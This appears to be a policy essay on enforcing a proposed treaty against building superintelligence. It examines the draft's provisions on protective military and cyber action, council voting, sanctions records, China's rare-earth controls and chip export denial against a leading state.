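A state accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the accuser can go to the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The Council can demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

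The actions open to the remaining parties include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Any party can take them on its own, without a vote, if it has credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits or is about to. The actions must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the acting party must first try milder measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

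Arms treaties usually leave such threats unspoken. Scher and colleagues state them openly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think it works better when everyone understands the consequences. They are thinking particularly of a government that wrongly believes a hastily built superintelligence would benefit it. Writing the threat down also lets them limit its use.

Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter as support for pre-emptive action, but whether Article 51 permits such action is disputed. Signing the treaty would not settle the question, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is also void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement, and many lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a norm. The best defence of Article XII is that its signatories would have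 consented beforehand, but whether a state can consent to future attacks on its own territory is also disputed. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act to preserve Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on that treaty when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and lawyers still disagree about whether the treaty permitted force at all.

The exit terms are more original. A state must give twelve months' notice and, within that time, remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or disable them under supervision. Article XII still applies after the state leaves. The Vienna Convention permits this because it releases a departing state from further obligations "unless the treaty otherwise provides". A leading state that left but kept its chips would be in breach, so the remaining parties would retain the remedies they would lose after an ordinary lawful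 exit.

Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective. They mention stronger ones, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

### A veto for the accused

The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. Article III requires consensus for all the Council's "proactive" decisions and lets either member veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Article X requires consensus for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The draft has no rule that stops an accused member from voting on its own case.

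If American intelligence found signs of a forbidden project in China, China could block an inspection. It could probably also block a finding of breach, and with it any call for sanctions. The draft does not define "proactive", so American lawyers might argue that a finding of breach is a reaction and needs no consensus. Chinese lawyers would disagree, and the Council would have to settle the point by consensus. China would have the same problem if the United States were the suspect.

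Each country would still have its own intelligence services and full access to the technical body's information, and any party could still act under Article XII. The Council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, but if consensus applies there too, the United States, for example, could veto condemnation of its own strike. The agreement therefore provides very little collective enforcement against the two most likely leaders. It mainly permits individual states to act against them on their own judgement, and few states besides the two superpowers could make much use of that permission.

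If the council had only two members, barring the accused from voting would leave its rival as the only judge, so the council has to be larger. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. Each member has one vote and most decisions need a simple majority, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones.

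Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly and reflects who holds power over AI, though they allow for new members. But a great power has less reason to join a treaty whose council can rule against it.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once proposed removing the veto. On 14 June 1946, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once controls were working and penalties were in place.

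Baruch listed five offences, from illegal possession of a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. The nations would fix the penalties in advance, and no state could veto its own punishment. His reason was that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left no time for a long debate.

An earlier American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to *international control*, a history published by the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Dean Acheson later wrote that Baruch's language on punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance.

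On 30 December, the commission approved a report containing the plan by ten votes to none (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, explained his government's objections in a speech to the UN Security Council in February 1947 (*Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He agreed that violators should be punished, but only by the Security Council under its existing rules, which required the great powers to be unanimous. He argued that dropping that requirement would mean assuming from the start that the great powers were the most likely to cheat. He also accused the United States of trying to preserve its monopoly, since it would keep making bombs until the control system was complete, whereas the Soviet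 Union wanted to ban the weapons first.

The veto was probably not the only obstacle. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, says that Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme. A plan without penalties might therefore have failed too.

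Still, the United States, which had the lead, wanted punishment to be certain, and the Soviet Union, which was behind, refused. The Americans could expect to judge others for some years, while the Soviet government could expect a majority against it in almost any vote. In an AI treaty, the leading state might likewise welcome strict penalties while it expected them to fall on its rivals, but reject them once it was planning to break the rules itself.

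Baruch relied on more than voting rules. He wanted his proposed international atomic authority, which would enforce the agreement, to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that its expertise would add to its legal power. He also wanted its plants spread among many countries. MIRI's draft gives its technical body no comparable strength.

Great powers have sometimes accepted rules that give them no veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both the United States and China have joined, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. MIRI's draft bases its inspections on the convention's but reverses the voting rule. The precedent is weaker than it looks because no party requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

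Trade law provides a better-tested case. Members of the World Trade Organization agreed in 1994 that rulings in disputes would take effect unless every member, including the winner, wanted to reject them. The United States won and lost many cases under this system. It then blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear appeals. So a great power may consent to penalties it cannot veto, at least when they are only commercial, and later disable the court by other means.

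### What law adds without compulsion

A legal finding can help the other states act together, although it cannot stop the leading state. Suppose that an embargo needs five supplier countries and fails if any one of them stays out. If each has an independent 70 per cent chance of joining, the chance that all five join is 17 per cent. If an agreed finding raises each country's chance to 90 per cent, the chance that all five join rises to 59 per cent. With a finding, every government knows when to act and knows that the others have received the same signal. The finding can also give governments grounds in domestic law to freeze assets or order companies to stop deliveries.

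Legitimacy may matter most inside the leading state. MIRI's draft cancels secrecy agreements that would stop people from reporting violations, and requires the parties to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An engineer on a secret project might be more willing to report it if the work were plainly illegal and another country had promised protection. Officials and companies might also hesitate to take part in such a project. All of this could happen without the leading government's cooperation, although a government that controlled its borders and communications could prevent much of it.

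Agreeing in advance on what will trigger a penalty saves time and raises *p*, the perceived chance of punishment. If the parties have already agreed that training above 10²⁴ FLOP will lead to an embargo, they don't have to negotiate a response while the project continues.

But a legal procedure can also give reluctant governments an excuse not to act. If sanctions require a finding that the leading state can veto, a country that fears losing its trade can say it is waiting for the Council. One remedy would be to reverse the default, so that sanctions began automatically when inspectors reported a breach or were refused entry, and continued unless a large majority voted to end them. The leading state could then no longer stop sanctions alone, and would have to persuade or frighten enough other members into voting with it.

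## Would economic sanctions still hurt?

Sanctions that begin automatically will deter a state only if it expects to lose more from them than it would gain from the breach. Sanctions have a mixed record even against small countries, and the leading state could have the world's largest and fastest-growing economy. It would probably recover quickly from an ordinary loss of trade, but it would have more to fear from losing a few inputs that it could not soon replace.

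### How sanctions work

Sanctions exploit countries' dependence on one another for customers, credit and supplies. Import bans deprive the target of customers, export bans deprive it of goods, and financial sanctions stop its banks and companies from borrowing or making payments abroad. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, describes two ways these losses could change a government's policy. The government may decide that the disputed issue isn't worth the losses, or its own people may force it to give way or overthrow it.

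Pape distinguishes sanctions of this kind, which work by punishment, from economic warfare, which weakens a rival's forces whether or not its government changes its mind. Cutting off chips to slow an AI project would be closer to economic warfare.

A threat of sanctions is often enough, because a government that expects to give in eventually can avoid the sanctions by giving in at once. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 576 of these attempts succeeded, 262 of them (45 per cent) before any sanctions began.

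Some of those threats were probably aimed at governments that had little reason to resist. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) found 11 cases that never went beyond a threat. Nine were successes, which the book calls "easy victories" over governments that were probably ready to change course. In 1996, for example, Paraguay's neighbours warned that they might expel it from their trade bloc, Mercosur, if its army commander overthrew the president, and the coup attempt collapsed. In one of the two failures, Western governments threatened East Germany with sanctions over the Berlin Wall in 1961. East Germany's government thought it needed the wall to survive, and the wall stood for 28 years.

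### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 sanctions cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A case could therefore count as a success even if the country got only part of what it wanted and sanctions contributed only modestly. Some cases had several targets, goals or phases, so the study has 204 entries.

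| Goal | Entries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| All goals | 204 | 34% |

Making a state give up superintelligence, or share control of it, would be a major change of policy.

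An earlier edition of the same study, from 1990, also reported a success rate of 34 per cent, and Pape re-examined the 40 successes behind that figure. He concluded that force or the threat of force had decided 18 of them. In another eight the target made no meaningful concession, six were ordinary commercial disputes, and three were unclear. That left five:

- The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933.
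- South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel in the mid-1970s.
- Canada decided in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.
- El Salvador agreed in 1987 not to release three men convicted of murdering Americans.
- Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China after India partly closed their border in 1989.

Pape also removed cases that he thought did not belong in the collection, which left five successes in 85 cases, or 6 per cent.

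Pape's standard may be too strict. He attributes the British and French withdrawal from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, but many historians attribute it in large part to American pressure on the pound. If they are right, financial dependence helped make a major power abandon a war it thought important. Pape also considers only whether sanctions can succeed without force. The remaining parties might use both, so it matters to them whether sanctions make other pressure more effective.

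The success rate in Morgan and colleagues' larger collection also depends on what is counted. It is 27 per cent if only full or partial concessions count as success, and 56 per cent if negotiated settlements count too and cases with unknown outcomes are left out. Nearly half of their cases are trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the academic consensus on the success rate at about 40 per cent for conventional sanctions and 20 per cent for most targeted ones, such as bans on luxury goods.

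### Large states and vital aims

These rates don't transfer directly to a superpower. In the median case Hufbauer and colleagues collected, the sanctioning side's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's, and the sanctions usually cost the countries imposing them almost nothing. An embargo on the United States or China would cost the remaining parties a great deal, which would make their threat to impose one less credible.

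In the same collection, sanctions seeking a major change of policy succeeded in 9 per cent of cases against autocracies, and in none where the two sides had been hostile beforehand. Both groups of cases are small, but they are relevant here because China is an autocracy, and it and the United States are more like adversaries than friends.

When the goal was a major change of policy, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 5.5 per cent of its output a year, compared with 0.7 per cent for failed ones. The successful ones lasted 3.7 years on average, which implies a total loss of about 20 per cent of one year's output. *H*, the harm from punishment in the deterrence formula, would then be about 20 points. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would put *G*, its gain from the breach, far higher.

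Pape doubts that even much greater losses would work. Sanctions cut Iraq's output by 48 per cent for more than five years in the 1990s, but its government did not yield. He gives three reasons why modern states hold out. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as the country's interests. Administrators find substitutes, as Britain did when its enemies tried to cut off its food in both world wars. And rulers can shift the burden onto people with little power. In Rhodesia, the incomes of black people fell under sanctions while the white minority's standard of living rose.

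Sanctions on superpowers have usually been too light to show what a full embargo would do. Hufbauer and colleagues list three US attempts, in 1975, 1978 and 1983, to win modest changes from the Soviet Union. All three failed, but none cost the Soviet economy more than about 0.01 per cent of its output.

### North Korea and South Korea

North Korea has withstood some of the heaviest sanctions of recent decades. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test, but at first they mainly covered weapons, related technology and luxury goods. The Council did not ban all coal and textile exports, two of the country's main sources of foreign money, until 2017. By the end of that year North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests and flown a missile that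 could probably reach the American mainland.

The later sanctions did hurt North Korea. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018. But the government kept its nuclear weapons, which it seems to regard as a guarantee of its survival, and outside analysts now estimate that it has around fifty warheads.

The United States had little left to take away from North Korea because, as Hufbauer and colleagues point out, it had already cut off almost all trade. A leading AI state would probably have far more trade to lose, but it would also have far more wealth and skill to replace what it lost. The timing is more worrying. The UN Security Council took more than three years to impose sanctions after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and over a decade more to make them severe. A leading state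 that had automated AI research might need much less time than that.

South Korea is the more hopeful case. The United States and Canada pressed it to cancel a planned reprocessing plant before it had either the plant or a bomb. But South Korea was also an ally that depended on American protection, and Pape admits that its reasons for canceling are unclear. Still, the case fits the general rule that preventing an act is easier than reversing it.

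The remaining parties could also reward compliance. Hufbauer and colleagues suggest that an offer to lift sanctions can help when the stakes are high. Libya, for example, handed over the suspects in the bombing of an American airliner and later gave up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The offer would have to be worth more to the leading state than what it gave up by complying, and such an offer becomes harder to make as the state's lead grows.

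### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state could escape economic pressure by growing until the rest of the world's economy hardly mattered to it. Tom Davidson's tentative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores how this might happen without aggression.

Economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that AGI could change this. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output and pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded. His model gives output at time *t* as

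*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose that two economies which do not trade with each other start at 60 and 40. When the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached only 60. When the larger reaches 240, the smaller is at 80, and the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60 per cent to 75.

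The equation implies infinite output at a finite date, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

Countries that trade freely with each other grow more like a single economy, so a country with 25 per cent of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves. It would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks an AI lead could take the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable gain would give the United States about 70 per cent.

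A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Davidson accepts that breaking off trade would be expensive, since the United States, for example, would have to rediscover how to build the chipmaking machines it now gets from the Dutch company ASML. But a leader with more than half of world output could stay ahead even if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, accepting slower growth for a while, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

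Davidson is least sure about diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to others. Companies in the leading country would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in Germany, and those robots could then build more robots there. To prevent this, the leading government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

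A total embargo by the remaining parties could help the leading state keep its lead. If they refused to buy its AI services and machines, they would have fewer products to learn from and copy. They might do better to keep buying its technology while withholding the supplies it needs most. The leading state would earn money from these sales, but that money would be of limited use if nobody would sell it those supplies.

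Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. He also considers the worry that if the larger part of the world could leave the smaller part behind, the winners might later split and do the same to one another. That worry might make the members of an alliance hesitate, but it would matter less to a single country, whose government could stop its regions from breaking away.

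### Growth against an embargo

Even steady growth could weaken sanctions if it were fast enough. If the leading state started with 25 per cent of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent, its share would reach about 52 per cent after five years and about 77 per cent after ten. No large economy has sustained growth anywhere near 30 per cent a year, so this example illustrates what AI might do and is not a forecast.

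Suppose an embargo cuts the leading state's output by 10 per cent once and doesn't change its growth rate. At 30 per cent growth a year, output returns to its old level in about five months. At 2.5 per cent, which is more typical of a rich country, recovery takes over four years. In both cases the state stays 10 per cent poorer than it would otherwise have been. But the embargo delays a fast-growing state by only a few months, and a government racing for dominance may care more about the delay than the lost output.

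The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the growth rate stays the same. Rapid growth would require enormous numbers of chips, robots and power stations, and a shortage of one essential material could make all of them slower to build. The next table adds a fall in growth to the initial loss of 10 per cent.

| Effect of the embargo | Leading state's share after five years | After ten years |
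|---|---|---|
| No embargo | 52% | 77% |
| Output falls 10%, growth stays at 30% | 49% | 75% |
| Output falls 10%, growth drops to 15% | 34% | 47% |
| Output falls 10%, growth drops to 5% | 25% | 27% |

The one-off loss makes little difference, but halving the growth rate keeps the leading state below half of world output for the whole decade. The table makes the embargo look better than it would be, because it leaves out the other countries' losses. These would grow the longer those countries waited to impose the embargo, since they would be cutting off trade with a quarter of the world economy at the start and half of it after five years.

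Timing also matters in Davidson's model. If the remaining parties acted while the leading state had less than half of world output, they would have the advantage of being the larger trading bloc. Once it had more than half, an embargo might only show that it could manage without their trade.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has shown how a supplier of essential inputs can put pressure on a much richer customer. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The United States imported only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, less than 0.001 per cent of its economic output. This dependence would look trivial in a model that measured it by the value of trade.

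In April 2025, during a dispute over new American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, are critical for the powerful magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Within weeks, a magnet shortage had interrupted production at several car factories, including a Ford plant in Chicago. In October, China added five more elements and claimed control over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff.

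He and Xi reached a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. China paused the October controls for a year. The United States dropped the threatened tariff and halved the 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. It also suspended, for a year, its port fees on Chinese ships and a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms.

China also made concessions, including a promise to buy American soybeans, so it is hard to say how much the rare-earth controls achieved by themselves. But the ownership rule was a security measure that Washington had introduced only about a month earlier, so the pressure seems to have affected more than tariffs.

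China has kept the threat in place since then. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). A separate pause in restrictions on other critical minerals bound for the United States now runs until 27 January (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). The April 2025 licensing rules have remained in force throughout.

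China's controls helped it win tariff cuts and the suspension of some rules, but the United States kept restricting the technology it considers most important. It tightened its chip controls in November 2026, while the truce was still in force, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the tighter controls among the strains on the truce. Giving up superintelligence would be a far larger concession than cutting tariffs or suspending those rules.

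Finding other suppliers has been slow. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. MP Materials planned to open a large new magnet factory, but not until 2028. In December 2026, some 20 months after the first controls, *Global Rift* still put China's share of the world's rare-earth refining at more than 90 per cent.

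An advanced AI might shorten that delay by designing magnets that need no rare earths or finding cheaper ways to refine them, but somebody would still have to build the plants. If the United States were the leading state, China could pressure it during those years. Sanctions would be harder to use if China were the leading state, because it could respond by cutting off rare earth supplies to the countries that imposed them.

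A government planning to break the treaty would also have time to prepare. It could buy several years' supply of rare earths, which are cheap and compact, and of some other essential materials. Inspectors who watched only data centres would miss this. Imports far above a country's normal use could be an early sign that its government expected an embargo.

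## Could cutting off chips still slow the leading state?

AI chips are the most important thing a superintelligence project might import, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Compute denial means withholding those chips, or the machines, parts and materials needed to make them. Its effect depends on which country leads, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips, Taiwan makes them, and China struggles to make its own.

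### Who controls the supply chain

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply data fast enough to keep it running. Factories use lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon wafers with light, then join the processor and memory in one package. One to three companies dominate most steps in the supply chain, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted MIRI's proposed agreement.

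| Step | Main companies | States in control | When a cut-off would be felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | With the next generation of chips |
| Making processors | TSMC | Taiwan | Within weeks |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Within weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Within months |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Within years, or sooner if repairs stop too |

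The timings are rough. Taiwan could stop deliveries almost at once, but a factory that already has its lithography machines can keep using them as long as it can get spare parts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, assumes about five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses the memory.

Making a chip requires all of these steps, so a state that is the only supplier for one of them can halt production alone. The Netherlands can do this by withholding extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits. South Korea has less power over memory because the American company Micron also makes it.

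The MIRI team concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined a coalition, it would be virtually impossible for any outside country to make state-of-the-art AI chips. That is a good answer to the worry that a small state might stay outside the treaty. But the leading state would more likely be the United States or China, in which case the coalition would have lost one of its two most important members.

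### How much each country produces

In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) put American AI chip production for 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents, and that of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at 62,000 to 160,000. The B300 is one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and weaker chips count as fractions of one.

Both figures are October 2025 projections from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP estimated that all the Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2025 would equal 3.34 million B300s. It assumed that this total would grow to 2.3 times that size in 2026, or 7.68 million, which implied the equivalent of 4.34 million new B300s. Nvidia was using 63 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, so IFP divided by 0.63 to include the other American designers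 and got 6.89 million. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth. If the installed total only doubled, the same method would give 5.3 million.

The range for Huawei comes from two outside forecasts. It leaves out other Chinese designers, which IFP thinks add about half as much again.

"American" here means designed by American companies. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so if the United States were the leading state, the figure of 6.89 million would mostly measure what Taiwan could withhold from it.

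Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher for both countries. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. If Nvidia still accounts for 63 per cent of American output, Huawei would make about 2.4 per cent of the American total, close to the top of IFP's range. The ratio is therefore fairly stable across the estimates, although the quantities are uncertain.

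### Installed chips and new chips

Production figures measure how many chips are made in a year, but a state's computing power depends on all the chips it has installed. Compute denial reduces the supply of new chips but leaves the installed ones running. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that implies efficiency triples every year.

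If a state's stock of chips doubles each year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute (the number of chips multiplied by what each can achieve) grows sixfold a year. Cutting off all new chips reduces that growth to threefold a year. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its starting level.

| Case | After one year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
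| No cut-off | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| Complete cut-off | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Cut-off, and 10% of chips fail each year | 2.7 | 7.3 | 20 |
| Cut-off, but the state has stockpiled as many chips as it had installed | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Cut-off, and efficiency only doubles each year | 2 | 4 | 8 |

After a complete cut-off, the state takes about 1.63 times as long (log 6 / log 3) to reach any level. A goal one year away takes about 20 months, and a goal three years away takes nearly five years. With the stockpile, the one-year goal isn't delayed, and the three-year goal takes about 4.3 years.

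Leaks greatly shorten the delay. If smugglers or a reluctant supplier let the leading state's stock of chips keep growing by 50 per cent a year, its effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The delay to the one-year goal then shrinks from about seven and a half months to a little over two, so stopping half of the growth in chips gains less than a third of the delay that stopping all of it would.

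Wear makes little difference over such short periods, and technicians could reduce its effect by taking working parts from broken servers. The MIRI team expects chips to become obsolete as well as wear out. AI companies have used each recent generation of chips to train their best models for about four years, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). But a chip becomes obsolete largely because competitors have better ones. If the remaining parties had stopped building stronger AI, the leading state could keep using its old chips for as long as they worked and it could afford the electricity.

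The least certain number is the yearly tripling of efficiency. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips, so a cut-off might slow this progress too. Automating AI research would speed it up, but automated researchers also run on chips, and a state with a fixed stock would have to divide it between them and their experiments.

### If the United States leads

Losing new chips would affect an American project quickly because so much of the existing stock is recent. According to IFP's figures, more than half of the Nvidia computing power installed worldwide at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old. Taiwan could stop most of the new supply by itself. South Korea could cut off most of the memory, and the Netherlands could refuse to sell or repair the machines that American factories would need to replace Taiwan's chips.

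The United States could respond through its export law. Under the foreign direct product rule, the law can cover goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology or equipment. Washington used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. The law could also cover ASML's EUV machines, because a factory in San Diego builds their light sources.

This law lets the United States forbid a sale but not force a Dutch company to deliver a machine. To restart deliveries, an American government would have to threaten to withhold parts and chip-design software. Carrying out that threat could leave ASML and TSMC unable to supply anyone. The remaining parties might accept going without new AI chips, since they would have promised not to build superintelligence anyway. They would find it much harder to accept a shortage of the advanced chips that the same factories make for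 phones, cars and hospitals.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all depend on American protection, which may be a bigger obstacle. Taiwan buys American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks, and the other three are American allies. Each would have to risk that protection to enforce the treaty, and Washington would know how reluctant they were.

China has no such reason to hesitate, but it has less control over the supply chain. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). It banned exports of gallium and some other minerals to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for tighter American chip controls, and suspended the ban in November 2025. To stop production of most AI chips, China would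 also have to withhold materials from the factories in Taiwan, even though it would need Taiwan's help.

American dependence on Taiwan is also shrinking. IFP notes that TSMC now makes some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona. Any machine that ASML delivers there before a breach stays there afterwards, so compute denial could weaken every year even while everyone keeps the treaty.

### If China leads

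China could become the leading state despite having far fewer chips. The treaty would make this easier, because the United States would have stopped. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of American technology controls, gives scenarios for 2027 in which the computing power installed in the United States is six to twelve times what Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad.

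Suppose American effective compute stopped growing and China, with a sixth as much, received no new chips. If China's methods became three times as efficient each year, it would catch up in about 20 months. With a twelfth as much, it would need about 27 months, so doubling the gap would add less than eight months. A larger hardware lead might therefore gain little time, though China would probably take longer than these estimates, since researchers with few chips and no foreign colleagues would find improvements more slowly.

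A cut-off would still deny China foreign high-bandwidth memory, which it needs for many of its AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, only about 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 430,000 would use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory, which suits only part of the work of running an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

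The reach of American law would help the remaining parties in this case. Chinese chipmakers still buy large amounts of equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, along with the parts and servicing that keep it running. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Senate, would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. If they refused, the United States would use its authority over foreign-made goods that contain or depend on American technology. Feith supports the bill, arguing that American controls cannot fully work while allied suppliers sell Chinese chipmakers what American companies cannot.

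### What export controls on China have achieved

The best evidence of what compute denial can do comes from the years the United States and its allies have spent denying China advanced chip technology. Since 2019, the United States has helped keep EUV machines out of China by coordinating with the Netherlands, and since 2022 it has also restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.

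Export controls have clearly held back Chinese hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes SMIC's difficulties to equipment controls, which have kept China's leading chipmaker at an older generation of technology. It forecasts that Nvidia's best chip will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. Huawei's newest chip has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

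But Chinese companies have found many ways to get foreign computing power:

- Smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025, according to an estimate that Feith cites. The middle figure, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power.
- Huawei bought about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, and Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before controls on it took effect, Epoch AI reports.
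- Chinese AI developers have rented chips in overseas data centres. IFP had forecast that this would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, The Straits Times reports.

The stockpiled memory kept Huawei's production going through 2025 and into 2026, so a government preparing to break the treaty could gain time by stockpiling memory as well as rare earths.

American policy also changed repeatedly. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and in December approved the much stronger H200. Under the licensing terms that followed in January, shipments to China could equal up to half of those to American customers, and buyers had to keep out prohibited users. Tang and Tran (2026) describe these terms in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* and doubt that American officials could check who was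 using the chips once they were in China. None had arrived by April, according to Feith, who thinks this may be partly due to resistance from Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips.

In November 2026 the United States moved to close the rental route with a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever the data centres are. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and makes it harder for foreign factories to make advanced chips for designers that the US government has not approved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out these terms. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to judge its results.

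Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, combined with an end to H200 sales, would double the gap in computing power in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030 the gap could be seventeenfold if China's own chip production grew slowly, or fivefold if it grew fast.

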